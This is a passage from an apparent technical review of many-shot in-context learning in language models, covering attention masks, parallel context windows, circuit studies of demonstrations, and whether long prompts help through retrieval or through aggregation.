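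Grouping similar messages didn't help on any dataset, even though it puts easily confused intents side by side. This is some evidence against the idea that demonstrations benefit mainly from fine contrasts. Swapping about five demonstrations per block restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on TREC-fine and most of it on NLU, which suggests that a little variety can help a lot. On Banking-77, it restored only about a third.

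Clinic-150 is the exception, since grouping by wording had almost no effect there and sorting by label had a very large one. This is probably because messages with similar wording can have different labels. The pool had about 1,000 Clinic-150 demonstrations, six or seven per label, so even a block of very similar messages would normally contain at least seven or eight labels, which may be enough variety to avoid the effect of sorting by label.

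Grouping also changes what the test query can attend to. When the method selects blocks by relevance, the query gets a narrower set of demonstrations from blocks of similar messages than from random blocks. The sink block, which every test query attends to, may also cover only one topic. Some of the loss could come from answering the query rather than from encoding the demonstrations. Re-encoding the same selected demonstrations with full attention would separate these two effects, but Xiao and colleagues don't report this test for grouped blocks.

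### What stored demonstrations keep from their neighbours

A demonstration's stored keys and values may also contain information about neighbouring demonstrations it attended to during encoding. Suppose demonstration 6 attended to demonstration 5 but not to demonstration 3, and a system later selects demonstrations 3 and 6 for a test query. The query may then receive some information about demonstration 5 through demonstration 6, even though demonstration 5 was not selected.

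Xiao and colleagues expected this to lower accuracy, so they compared reusing stored vectors with reading the demonstrations afresh, both for individually selected demonstrations and for whole blocks. They used a tenth of the pool each time. Reusing stored vectors lowered accuracy by three to four points with individual demonstrations and by zero to two points with whole blocks.

This fits the idea that stored demonstrations work best alongside the neighbours they had during encoding, but with the 30,000-token pool, the two kinds of selection reached the same accuracy when the vectors were reused, 79% on Llama2-32k and 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Individual selection lost more because its accuracy with fresh reading was higher, at 82% and 86%. When the model reads individually selected demonstrations afresh, those most like the test query become one another's context. The gain from fresh reading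 may come from these new neighbours, and losing the old ones may do little harm. Whole blocks did better on reuse only with the 90,000-token pool, at 88% against 86% for individual selection.

The same team also changed the order of stored blocks on Llama2-32k, always leaving the sink block first. Reversing the others lowered average accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%. When the model read the blocks again in reversed order, accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 85.7%, so the order itself isn't much of a problem. Xiao and colleagues think the stored vectors depend on order because each block attended to the two before it, and the reversal puts those two after it.

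A second reordering makes this explanation less convincing. Arranging the stored blocks from least to most relevant also separates most of them from their original neighbours, yet average accuracy was 83.5%, no worse than in the original order. Having the most relevant blocks closest to the test query might have offset the damage, but that arrangement gained only 0.3 points when the blocks were read afresh. Reversing the blocks also affected datasets unevenly, lowering accuracy by about seven points on Banking-77 and Clinic-150 but only one to three on the others. Stored blocks aren't interchangeable, but it's uncertain how much of their content depends on their neighbours.

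### What passes between demonstrations in short prompts

Circuit studies can show what information the links carry by changing it on one set of links at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. In an early and influential account, *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that label words gather information from the demonstrations in the shallow layers, and that the deep layers then extract it to make the prediction. Later work often took this to mean that the model processes each demonstration separately and combines the results at the end.

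Bakalova and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They kept the links from each input to its own output, from the outputs to the last position of the prompt, and from the test query to that position. They blocked all other links between different parts of the prompt, so the demonstrations couldn't exchange information. In another version, they restored the links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten demonstrations.

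| Task | Gemma-2 2B, all links | No exchange | Neighbour links restored | Gemma-2 27B, all links | No exchange | Neighbour links restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Name an athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 | 97 | 86 | 94 |
| Name a country's capital | 88 | 41 | 80 | 89 | 80 | 89 |
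| Capitalise a word | 99 | 55 | 94 | 100 | 34 | 68 |

Processing the examples separately is nearly enough for copying, but not for capitalising in either model. When capitalising, the small model loses more than half its accuracy, while the large one loses only nine points. With 100 test queries per task, differences of a few points mean little.

The "no exchange" condition is stricter than any of the block masks, and it also blocks the links from the demonstrations to the text of the test query, which the block masks leave in place. Some of the benefit of the demonstrations comes through those links. In the capitals task, the small model used earlier countries to help recognise both later demonstrations and the test query as being about countries.

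Bakalova and colleagues next replaced the information on particular links with activations from altered prompts. In the capitals task, they altered the information that stored outputs could hold about the inputs of earlier demonstrations. Replacing the earlier countries with random words lowered the small model's accuracy from 80% to 65%, but replacing them with other countries left it at 77%. In the capitalising task with ten demonstrations, replacing the earlier outputs with unrelated capitalised words didn't significantly lower accuracy, but replacing them with anything other than capitalised words did. Without information about the type of output, the model more often just copied a word.

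In these tasks, neighbours mainly provide format, meaning what kind of thing the inputs and outputs are. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced earlier demonstrations with other correct ones, accuracy hardly changed, so the model seems to use little information from the links about any particular demonstration. This is some evidence against contrast as the main benefit, but it may not apply to Banking-77, because a prompt about capitals rarely repeats an answer and so has no groups of demonstrations with the same label for the model to tell apart.

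### Ambiguous demonstrations

Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same form in the present and the past, so a demonstration like "put, put" fits both the past-tense task and simple copying. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts of ten demonstrations, seven of which used such verbs. Gemma-2 2B still answered 95% of the test queries correctly. When the demonstrations could not exchange information, its accuracy was 56%, and most of the wrong answers were copies. Restoring the links between neighbours raised accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of links, including some through the separators inside each demonstration, raised it to about 90%.

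The model's encoding of the ambiguous demonstrations may include information from the clear ones that the task is about tense. To test this, the team replaced the keys and values that the last position received from the ambiguous demonstrations with ones from a prompt in which every verb was ambiguous. Accuracy stayed at 90%, so the model didn't need to get that information from them. Doing the same to the clear demonstrations lowered accuracy to 2%. More surprisingly, accuracy fell to 46% when the clear demonstrations' keys and values came from a prompt in which every verb was clear. A clear demonstration evidently has more influence when the model has encoded it alongside ambiguous ones.

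Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They studied function vectors, which are the combined outputs of certain attention heads at the last token. Adding one to the model's activations on a prompt with no demonstrations can make the model perform the task. To see what attention between demonstrations contributes, they set it to zero but still let the last token attend to every demonstration. This is much like a "self only" mask with one demonstration per block.

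In a past-tense prompt, three of the ten demonstrations were clear. Without exchange, those three got 32% of these heads' attention to demonstrations, barely more than an equal share of 30%. With exchange, they got 61%. Neighbours thus helped the model select which demonstrations to rely on. In tasks without ambiguous demonstrations, exchange had a milder effect. These heads attend more to recent demonstrations, and with ten demonstrations, exchange shifted some of that attention to earlier ones.

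Wang and colleagues then combined activations from runs with and without exchange. They took the queries and keys from one run and the values from the other. Queries and keys determine where attention goes, and values determine what it returns. They scored each resulting function vector by how well it made the model perform the task without demonstrations. Exchange usually helped more through the queries and keys than through the values, where it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

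They also found that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that its demonstrations produce separately. This held with and without exchange between demonstrations, but the weights differed. If neighbours mainly affect how much weight a demonstration gets, a few dozen nearby ones might be enough, which would fit the good results with blocks of 50.

The results for long classification prompts don't fully support the idea that exchange between examples matters mainly through the keys. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the keys from a run with full attention and the values from isolated blocks, and this didn't consistently beat simpler repairs. Isolating many blocks may damage the values in ways that don't appear with ten short demonstrations.

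### From ten demonstrations to a thousand

This circuit evidence comes from short prompts. Bakalova and colleagues, Gao and Gao, and Wang and colleagues all used no more than a dozen demonstrations in their main experiments. Wang and colleagues also ran a preliminary check with 20, but it covered only the weighted sum, on two tasks.

Bakalova and colleagues used somewhat longer prompts when they trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt had 10 to 40 examples. Each example paired a list of 20 numbers with an output calculated from it by a hidden rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new list. Models trained without links between examples did far better than chance, but those with few layers made much larger errors than models trained with all the links. Adding links between the outputs closed most or all of that gap. A deeper model may be able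 to do at the end of the prompt the work that a shallow one has to start while reading the examples. That would fit the finding of Cai and colleagues that trained models can often do without exchange between demonstrations.

A prompt of a thousand demonstrations has plenty of information about the format, unlike a prompt of three. TREC has only six labels, so a sink block of 50 demonstrations shows the format and almost certainly most of the labels. The other demonstrations in each demonstration's own block provide more contrasts and help with ambiguous questions. Yet on TREC, Xiao and colleagues measured 24% accuracy with the sink block alone and 91% with two local blocks added. Those two blocks seem unlikely to supply enough new information about six question types to explain a 67-point gain. At least on this dataset, most of the benefit of nearby blocks probably comes from keeping the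 attention pattern close to those in training.

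## Which tasks suffer when examples are read apart?

Bertsch et al. and Xiao et al. tested the sink-and-local mask only on short texts with a fixed list of labels. On such tasks, one similar demonstration can reveal the answer, and the mask still lets the test query attend to it. The good results may not hold for mathematics problems or news summaries, where the demonstrations rarely contain the answer.

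### Similar examples or all examples

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, sorted tasks by how much they depend on similar demonstrations. (This is a later title of the paper that objected to unequal access.) They used BM25 to find the demonstrations most and least similar to each test query. They then ran the model once without the most similar tenth and once without the least similar tenth. Their sample learning ratio compares the two scores, averaged over seven prompt lengths $\ell$ from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

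$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\ell} \frac{A_{\text{without least similar}}(\ell)}{A_{\text{without most similar}}(\ell)}$$

If a model scores 70 without the least similar tenth of the demonstrations and 56 without the most similar tenth, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio of one means the similar demonstrations are no more useful than the dissimilar ones.

Across six models, the ratio was well above one for Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC-fine. It was lower but still above one for DialogRE, which asks how the people in a television dialogue are related. Only one reasoning task had a high ratio. It resembles classification because the model has to name the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. Zou and colleagues call these five "similar-sample" tasks.

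They put eleven other tasks, with ratios close to one, in an "all-sample" group: five sets of mathematics problems, summaries of BBC news, graduate-level science questions with explanations, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, and three puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard (sorting words, closing brackets in the right order and identifying the type of error in a translation).

So three of the five datasets used to test the mask are similar-sample tasks, and the other two, TREC and NLU, are much like them.

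Removing the most similar tenth can also remove every demonstration with the right label, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. Zou and colleagues checked this by replacing the similar demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification still had the highest ratios, but accuracy fell less than before, so missing labels probably explain part of the original effect.

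In another test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B classified Banking-77 and Clinic-150 messages using only the most similar tenth of the demonstrations. When the full prompt was 64,000 tokens long, the models did about as well with this tenth as with the full set. But a tenth was still about 270 demonstrations for Banking-77, since by the paper's counts a prompt of that length holds about 2,700.

The all-sample label is harder to interpret, because a ratio near one could mean that every demonstration matters equally or that none matters much. To tell these apart, Zou and colleagues lengthened the prompts with either new demonstrations or copies of the existing ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, copies did as well as new demonstrations on ARC-Challenge and word sorting, so the model had learned nothing extra from the new ones. Dropping those two tasks leaves nine "strong" all-sample tasks.

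The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the twelve models, all with full attention.

| Model | Similar-sample, 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | Strong all-sample, 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 31.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 | 49.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 47.4 | 50.8 | 48.2 |
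| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 62.4 |

Increasing the context from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens adds 36 to 41 points on similar-sample tasks but only one to four on the strong all-sample tasks. These all-sample tasks are therefore a poor test of a mask, at least with these models from 2024, because the mask has so little gain to remove. A large drop in score would mean the mask had disrupted something else in the model.

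Full attention isn't always a reliable baseline either. With 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B fell to 13.9 on the strong all-sample tasks. In one math problem, it counted 84 ways to choose two pizza toppings from nine, but with 16,000 tokens it had correctly answered 36.

### A rule that no single example reveals

A task can require every demonstration even if the demonstrations don't need to attend to one another. Suppose a prompt gives four pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule, *y* = *ax* + *b*, and the test query asks for *y* when *x* is 10. One pair isn't enough to find the rule, because a pair such as (3, 11) fits *y* = 3*x* + 2, *y* = 2*x* + 5 and infinitely many other lines.

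The model could combine the pairs during encoding. If the first pair is (1, 5) and the second is (3, 11), the model can attend to the first while encoding the second and compute that *y* rises by 6 when *x* rises by 2, so the slope is 3 and *b* is 2. The stored vectors of the second pair would then contain the whole rule, and the model could retrieve it from them when processing the test query.

It could also combine them at the query. Each pair can supply four numbers that depend on nothing outside it:

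| Pair | *x* | *y* | *x*² | *xy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 56 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 36 | 120 |
| Average | 3.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 53.5 |

Attention returns a weighted average, so a head that attends equally to all four pairs gets exactly the last row. The usual formula for fitting a line needs only these averages, written here with bars:

$$a = \frac{\overline{xy} - \bar x\,\bar y}{\overline{x^2} - \bar x^2} = \frac{53.5 - 43.75}{15.5 - 12.25} = 3, \qquad b = \bar y - a\bar x = 12.5 - 10.5 = 2$$

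Both routes give 32. The second route works even under a "self only" mask with one pair per block, though most of the calculation then has to happen at the test query, in the layers that remain after the averages arrive.

Researchers have built networks that read examples separately. *DeepOSets* (2024) learns a function from a set of example pairs, whose order doesn't matter, and processes the pairs in parallel. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with DeepSet, which encodes each example separately and then pools the results. On linear regression, DeepSet did better under a variety of shifts between the training and test data. Transformers also did very well there once the demonstrations had identical positions.

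These networks learned to solve this kind of problem in training, so they show that the second route is possible but not that a language model uses it. That route may also need many layers, as it did in the small regression transformers of Bakalova and colleagues.

The example also shows how a block mask could pass such a test too easily. Two pairs are enough to determine a straight line, so any block with two or more pairs contains enough information to find the rule. A rule with 20 unknown numbers needs at least 20 pairs, so with ten pairs per block, the model would have to combine information from several blocks.

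### Answers that take several steps

Yang and colleagues compared parallel context windows with an ensemble, and also tested the windows on HotpotQA without giving the model any documents. The model had to rely on facts from its training and use chain-of-thought, reasoning step by step to the answer. The team wrote 18 demonstrations, each with a question, a line or two of reasoning and an answer. One compares the founding dates of two magazines to decide which is older.

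LLaMA 7B and Vicuna 13B answered 500 questions with each of three random draws of demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. In each row, the ordinary prompt has the same number of demonstrations as the blocks.

| Demonstrations | Blocks | LLaMA 7B, ordinary prompt | LLaMA 7B, blocks | Vicuna 13B, ordinary prompt | Vicuna 13B, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 1 | 14.53 | 0.07 | 16.93 | 0.20 |
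| 3 | 3 of 1 | 18.60 | 0.67 | 23.00 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 20.13 | 19.13 | 23.60 | 23.40 |
| 6 | 3 of 2 | 20.13 | 16.27 | 23.60 | 22.47 |
| 12 | 2 of 6 | 19.87 | 19.07 | 24.07 | 23.07 |
| 12 | 3 of 4 | 19.87 | 18.27 | 24.07 | 22.80 |
| 18 | 2 of 9 | 20.27 | 19.53 | 24.60 | 24.10 |
| 18 | 3 of 6 | 20.27 | 18.27 | 24.60 | 22.80 |

The blocks score lower in all 16 comparisons, but the loss is much larger when each block holds only one demonstration, where a score of 0.07% means one right answer in 1,500 attempts. With at least two demonstrations per block, the loss is between 0.2 and 3.9 points. The number of blocks can't explain the collapse, because two blocks of one demonstration score almost nothing on LLaMA 7B, while two blocks of three score 19.13%.

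Accuracy also drops sharply on many classification tasks when each demonstration has its own block. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B with three context windows' worth of demonstrations, split into either three large blocks or one block per demonstration. Switching from three blocks to one per demonstration lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 1.6% on Banking-77 and from 68.1% to 0.4% on Clinic-150, but only from 95.5% to 82.1% on DBPedia. The near-zero scores on HotpotQA are therefore probably not specific to reasoning.

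Encoding each demonstration in its own block does not always destroy reasoning. Yang, Chen and Chen found that four newer models still averaged 38.3% on GSM8K with eight demonstrations encoded separately, before any correction. But in a Llama-2 chat model, they measured an average relative drop of 49% from separate encoding across GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU, and they singled out GSM8K as badly affected.

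Yang and colleagues blame the repeated positions for the losses, but their experiments change the positions and the mask together, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. They also don't report results for a prompt with a single demonstration, which would show whether one is enough for these models to answer in the right form.

A small loss remains with larger blocks. With three blocks, LLaMA 7B scores 18.27% at both 12 and 18 demonstrations, about two points below the ordinary prompts, or ten questions out of 500. Extra demonstrations made up for the loss on Banking-77 but can't here, because even an ordinary prompt gains almost nothing beyond six.

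The team also sorted the wrong answers to 100 questions by type. Reasoning errors made up 16.3% of wrong answers with ordinary prompts and 34.1% with blocks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with totals of 86 and 88 wrong answers, respectively.

| Type of error | Ordinary prompt | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the question | 9 | 17 |
| Drew a false inference | 2 | 9 |
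| Gave no reasoning | 3 | 4 |
| Not a reasoning error, mostly invented facts | 70 | 52 |
| Other, such as repeated sentences | 2 | 6 |

The total number of errors hardly changed, but reasoning errors roughly doubled. The model invented fewer facts, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model that misreads the question may go wrong before it needs the fact. Yang and colleagues don't say which model or block size the sample came from, but the blocks must have held more than one demonstration, because blocks of one would have made nearly every answer wrong.

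The demonstrations cover unrelated topics, so none of them needed a fact from another. If the increase in reasoning errors is real, the models must have learned less about how to answer when the demonstrations were encoded separately.

### Facts spread over several texts

Documents differ from demonstrations because one document can determine what to look for in another. Ratner and colleagues tested parallel context windows on HotpotQA with ten documents per question, two of which were needed to answer it. The prompts had no demonstrations, and the models read the documents either in one sequence or in five separate blocks of two.

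| Question type | Jurassic-1 7.5B, one sequence | Five blocks | Jurassic-1 17B, one sequence | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 15.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% | 28.7% |
| Bridge | 21.6% | 16.5% | 27.1% | 24.0% |

A comparison question might ask whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. The model can get each number from a separate text and compare them at the end. A bridge question might ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. A text about Thom Yorke's birth helps only if the model knows that he is the singer, and that fact is in another text. Ratner and colleagues think this dependency is why reading the texts separately hurts performance on bridge questions.

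If the documents were distributed at random, the two needed ones were in the same block just one time in nine. The model can still answer when neither document can attend to the other, by picking up Yorke's name at the test query in one layer and using it to find his date of birth in a later layer. Some correct answers may also come from memory, since LLaMA 7B answers about 20% of HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents.

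Later results suggest that the lack of attention between passages explains only part of such losses. Yang, Chen and Chen tested models on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions chain several simpler ones together. Llama-3-8B scored 27.9 with short passages in one sequence and 18.8 with longer passages in parallel windows. With APE's adjustments to attention, it scored 26.2, although attention between passages was still blocked. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B fell and recovered similarly, while Mistral-7B scored higher with parallel windows than with one sequence. The sequential runs used much shorter passages, so the two setups aren't directly comparable, but better attention at the query evidently recovered much of the loss.

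These results don't transfer directly to demonstrations. A document contains part of the answer, whereas a demonstration shows how to do the task and is usually complete. Demonstrations are most like the documents in a bridge question when one is needed to interpret another. For example, "put → put" could show either copying or the past tense, and a second demonstration can resolve the ambiguity.

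### Other tasks

Ratner and colleagues also tested parallel context windows on tasks where the model copies a phrase from the test text. With three blocks instead of one, the 17-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 improved from 88.0% to 91.7% at finding airline names and from 83.8 to 85.1 on SQuAD. Isolated demonstrations can therefore help with more than choosing a label. But the three blocks together held three times as many demonstrations as the baseline, so it is unknown how much isolation itself hurts performance.

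The LOFT experiment of Yang, Chen and Chen does hold the demonstrations constant, and it includes one of the strong all-sample tasks, identifying translation errors. With full attention, Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.9% with at most five demonstrations, 42.2% with half of the 32,000-token prompt and 46.7% with all of it. With adjusted isolated encoding, it scored 45.6%, which may be only one answer fewer than with full attention. The model kept most of the gain from extra demonstrations on a task that depends little on similar demonstrations.

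On a date-calculation task, the model scored 46.7% with full attention and 43.3% with isolated encoding. The isolated score was also lower than the score for full attention with half the demonstrations. Two other tasks showed no difference, but on one of them, tracking seven shuffled objects, the model got only 8.9% right either way.

Two methods that combine blocks only after encoding have also beaten ordinary prompts on harder tasks. Huang, Huang and Huang beat them on BIG-Bench Hard by adding up the scores from separate runs. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) describes a trained system that turns each block of demonstrations into a small set of extra weights and adds the sets together. With 4 to 16 demonstrations, it outperformed ordinary in-context learning on MMLU and ARC-Challenge in all three base models. But Zou and colleagues found that copies worked as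 well as new demonstrations on ARC-Challenge, so the result there is weak evidence that the system can combine information from different demonstrations.

There is some contrary evidence for long prompts with worked reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports accuracy for five random orders of the same demonstrations. The variation between orders grew with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks but stayed low on other tasks. This could mean that demonstrations of reasoning depend more on what the model read before them.

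The effect of reordering could also mean only that the demonstrations closest to the test query have more influence. The published comparison uses Qwen3-14B for the reasoning tasks and Qwen2.5-14B for the others, so the difference between the two groups of tasks may come partly from the models. Repeating the reorderings on one model with a block mask, while keeping the last few demonstrations fixed, would help separate these explanations.

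## Do these experiments show retrieval rather than aggregation?

For short classification tasks, where the sink-and-local mask does little harm, Bertsch and colleagues argue that long prompts help mainly through retrieval in context.

1. A longer prompt gives the test query more demonstrations to draw on, and it gives each demonstration more others to take context from.
2. A mask that cuts most long-range links between demonstrations costs little accuracy, so the extra context isn't the main benefit.
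3. With the block size fixed, adding blocks still raises accuracy, so the main benefit is the larger number of demonstrations available to the test query.
4. A larger number helps because it is more likely to include demonstrations relevant to the query, which attention then picks out.
5. The gain therefore comes from finding relevant examples, and not from learning a better task boundary (a better rule for where one label ends and another begins).

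The claim in step 2 has good support for models with seven or eight billion parameters, but only as it applies to direct attention between distant demonstrations. Information can still pass from block to block, and accuracy collapses without nearby context.

The comparison behind step 3 changes both the number of demonstrations and the amount of context each one can attend to. Bertsch and colleagues compare one block with many blocks of the same size. In a single block of 50, a demonstration can attend to 24.5 others on average. In a prompt of sixteen such blocks, the average is about 156, roughly six times as many, because demonstrations in later blocks can also attend to the sink block and neighbouring blocks. A better comparison would start from a prompt that already has several blocks, since going from ten blocks to sixteen adds 60% more demonstrations but only 8% more context for each.

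The main gap in the argument is at step 4. A larger set may contain a closer match, but it also contains more moderately similar demonstrations that share a label, and the test query could combine those. Every mask in these experiments lets the query attend to all the demonstrations, so the results can't distinguish retrieval from aggregation.

Part of the problem is that Bertsch and colleagues contrast retrieval with "aggregating a complex decision boundary by better contextualizing across examples", which is aggregation during encoding. The masks test for that kind of aggregation but not for aggregation at the query.

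### The same mask allows copying or voting

Suppose a prompt has six demonstrations, each in its own block, so that none contains any information about the others. One has label A, three have label B and two have label C. One attention head gives each demonstration *j* a score $s_j$, and each label collects the weight of its demonstrations:

$$P(y) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j = y} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l}}$$

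The table shows two test queries that differ only in how closely they match the demonstration labelled A.

| Score of A | Scores of the three Bs | Scores of the two Cs | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 31% | 56% | 14% |

The demonstration labelled A is the closest match in both rows. With a score of 3, it outweighs all the others combined, and the head in effect copies its label. With a score of 1.5, it still outweighs each B demonstration individually, but the three Bs together get more weight, so the head favours B. The mask and the stored vectors are the same in both rows.

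The example also shows why a better task boundary doesn't require demonstrations to attend to each other. With three Bs, A wins if its score is above 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10. Adding a fourth B with a score of 1 raises the threshold to 1 + ln 4, or about 2.39. If A scores 2.2 for a test query, the addition changes the answer from A to B. The new demonstration moves the boundary even though it is less similar to the query than the A demonstration is, and no attention passes between it and the other demonstrations.

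Longer prompts raise the threshold further, which makes copying from one demonstration harder unless they also bring closer matches. A prompt of 1,500 Banking-77 messages has about 19 per intent on average. If the 19 messages of a rival intent all have the same score, a single close match needs a score about 2.9 higher to outweigh them.

A real model has many heads and layers, so some heads could retrieve from single demonstrations while others aggregate across them. The parallel ensemble is an extreme case of aggregation, and its accuracy usually matched that of parallel context windows. Processing demonstrations separately is therefore compatible with combining them afterwards.

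### Limiting what the test query can attend to

Testing for aggregation at the query requires hiding some of the demonstrations from the query. The complete method of Xiao and colleagues comes closest to doing this. It stores the whole pool under the sink-and-local mask, then uses BM25 to score each block of 50 demonstrations by the words it shares with the test query. The query attends to only 30% of the pool, which consists of the first block, regardless of its relevance, and the highest-scoring of the other blocks.

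With 30,000 tokens of demonstrations and Llama2-32k, the method kept 97% of the best method's accuracy on average. With 90,000 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 99%. (The published average for the shorter pool is 84%, but the five dataset scores average 82%, which fits the 97% better.)

The query can therefore do without most of the pool. But 30% of the pool is still 240 to 345 demonstrations in the shorter pools and 720 to 1,035 in the longer ones. The pool of 800 Banking-77 messages has only about ten per intent, so the 240 that the query attends to could include all ten with the right label. The result therefore doesn't count against a vote among the relevant demonstrations.

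The filter is also coarse. A random block of 50 contains an average of 0.65 messages with any particular Banking-77 intent. Even well-chosen blocks consist mostly of messages with other intents.

Several of the experiments together partly test whether accuracy depends on how the demonstrations are encoded or on which demonstrations the query can attend to. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets for Llama2-32k with the shorter pools.

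| Demonstrations the query can attend to | Read with full attention | Stored under the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 84% | 82% |
| 30%, chosen one by one | 85% | – |
| 30%, chosen in blocks | – | 82% |
| 10%, chosen one by one | 82% | 79% |
| 10%, chosen in blocks | 79% | 79% |

Hiding nine tenths of the pool, which leaves 80 to 115 demonstrations, lowers accuracy by two to five points. The original Llama-2 averaged only 67.2% with 100 to 162 random demonstrations, so which demonstrations the query attends to makes a large difference, even allowing for the change of model. This is the best evidence in these experiments that relevant demonstrations account for most of the accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model uses one of them or combines dozens.

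The effect varied by dataset. Keeping 30% of the demonstrations, chosen individually, raised accuracy from 81% to 84% on Banking-77 but lowered it from 86% to 83% on Clinic-150. On Clinic-150, either BM25 missed useful demonstrations or some of the less similar ones helped.

Both columns of the table also fall short of a proper test. In the left column, the model receives only the selected demonstrations, so the others are absent from the encoding as well as from what the query can attend to. In the right column, the selected demonstrations may still contain information from neighbours that the query can't attend to. Neither column includes a run with the same number of demonstrations chosen at random from the same pool.

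Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when the query could attend to only five blocks in each layer. But they tested this where isolating the blocks from each other had already severely reduced accuracy, so the gain could come from removing surplus attention sinks rather than from better retrieval.

### Discarding stored vectors

Some methods save memory by deleting parts of the key-value cache, so the query can attend only to tokens selected by attention instead of shared words. One of these, PyramidKV, adds up the attention that each stored token receives from the last 64 tokens of the prompt and keeps the tokens with the highest totals. With messages of 20 to 27 tokens, those 64 tokens would cover the test query and about two demonstrations.

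Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, tested such methods on long prompts, including many-shot ones, to find the smallest memory footprint at which each method keeps at least 90% of full-attention performance. For in-context learning, the best method was a version of PyramidKV that deletes tokens while the model is processing the prompt.

The PyramidKV result is consistent with the query relying on a small part of the prompt, but it isn't evidence that the query relies on a few demonstrations, because PyramidKV selects tokens rather than whole demonstrations. It could delete most of each message and still keep the label tokens from hundreds of demonstrations, which is all that a vote requires. The footprint also sums memory use over time, so it can't be converted into a number of visible demonstrations.

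*SCBench* (2024), a benchmark for long-context methods, reports a result that seems to favour aggregation less than one might expect. It groups many-shot in-context learning with summarising documents and finding statistics of long number lists, as tasks that need information from the whole prompt. When several turns of one conversation shared a prompt, using SnapKV to cut Llama-3.1-8B's cache to 1/32 of its size raised this group's score from 35.1 to 37.9, while the score for exact string retrieval fell from 57.1 to 6.1. When separate requests shared the prompt, however, the group's score fell from 43.6 to 35.7. The published averages combine in-context learning with the other two tasks, so we can't tell from them how many demonstrations it needs.

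Xiao and colleagues argue against permanently deleting demonstrations from the cache in many-shot prompts, because different queries benefit from different demonstrations. An experiment that restricts which demonstrations a query can attend to should therefore keep the full cache and mask parts of it separately for each query.

### Choosing similar demonstrations

On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues compared random demonstrations with ones that BM25 selected for each test query. BM25 selection raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

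Retrieval in context and voting can both explain why selecting messages with BM25 matters less in a long prompt. A single random message has about a 1 in 77 chance of having the right intent, while 1,500 random messages probably include a close match that the model can retrieve without BM25's help. But those 1,500 messages also include about 19 with the right intent, which is enough to outweigh a rival intent in a vote, so the extra ones that BM25 supplies make less difference.

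The gap between random and BM25 selection would also shrink somewhat however the model used the prompt, because the two methods choose more of the same messages as the prompt grows. A random sample of 1,500 messages includes 15% of the 10,003 in the training set, and if both methods used the whole set, their prompts would contain the same messages. When fewer than 1,500 messages share a meaningful word with the query, the BM25 prompt is partly random.

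Bertsch and colleagues support the retrieval explanation with a second comparison, in which prompts with a few well-chosen demonstrations do about as well as very long ones. On Banking-77, the original Llama-2, whose context window holds about 100 messages, reached 93.2% with demonstrations selected by BM25. Llama2-80k can take in 1,750 messages but peaked at 88.1% with random ones. Most random demonstrations are therefore unnecessary if better ones are available.

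This doesn't show what the model does with the better demonstrations. BM25 could choose from the whole training set, which has about 130 messages per intent, so a selection of 100 could contain dozens with the right label. The single closest message also doesn't seem to be enough. Accuracy with one random demonstration is presumably low, so adding 51.5 points would probably still leave accuracy with one retrieved demonstration well below 93%. If so, the other similar messages must have helped, by correcting a poor first match or by adding weight to the right label.

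*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) tests a method that stores a large fixed set of demonstrations and adds a few that are similar to each test query. This method matched or beat the best selection strategy across various tasks. The similar demonstrations improve results even alongside a large fixed set. They could do so by giving the model a closer match to copy or by shifting the combined evidence from all the demonstrations, so this result is also compatible with both retrieval and aggregation.

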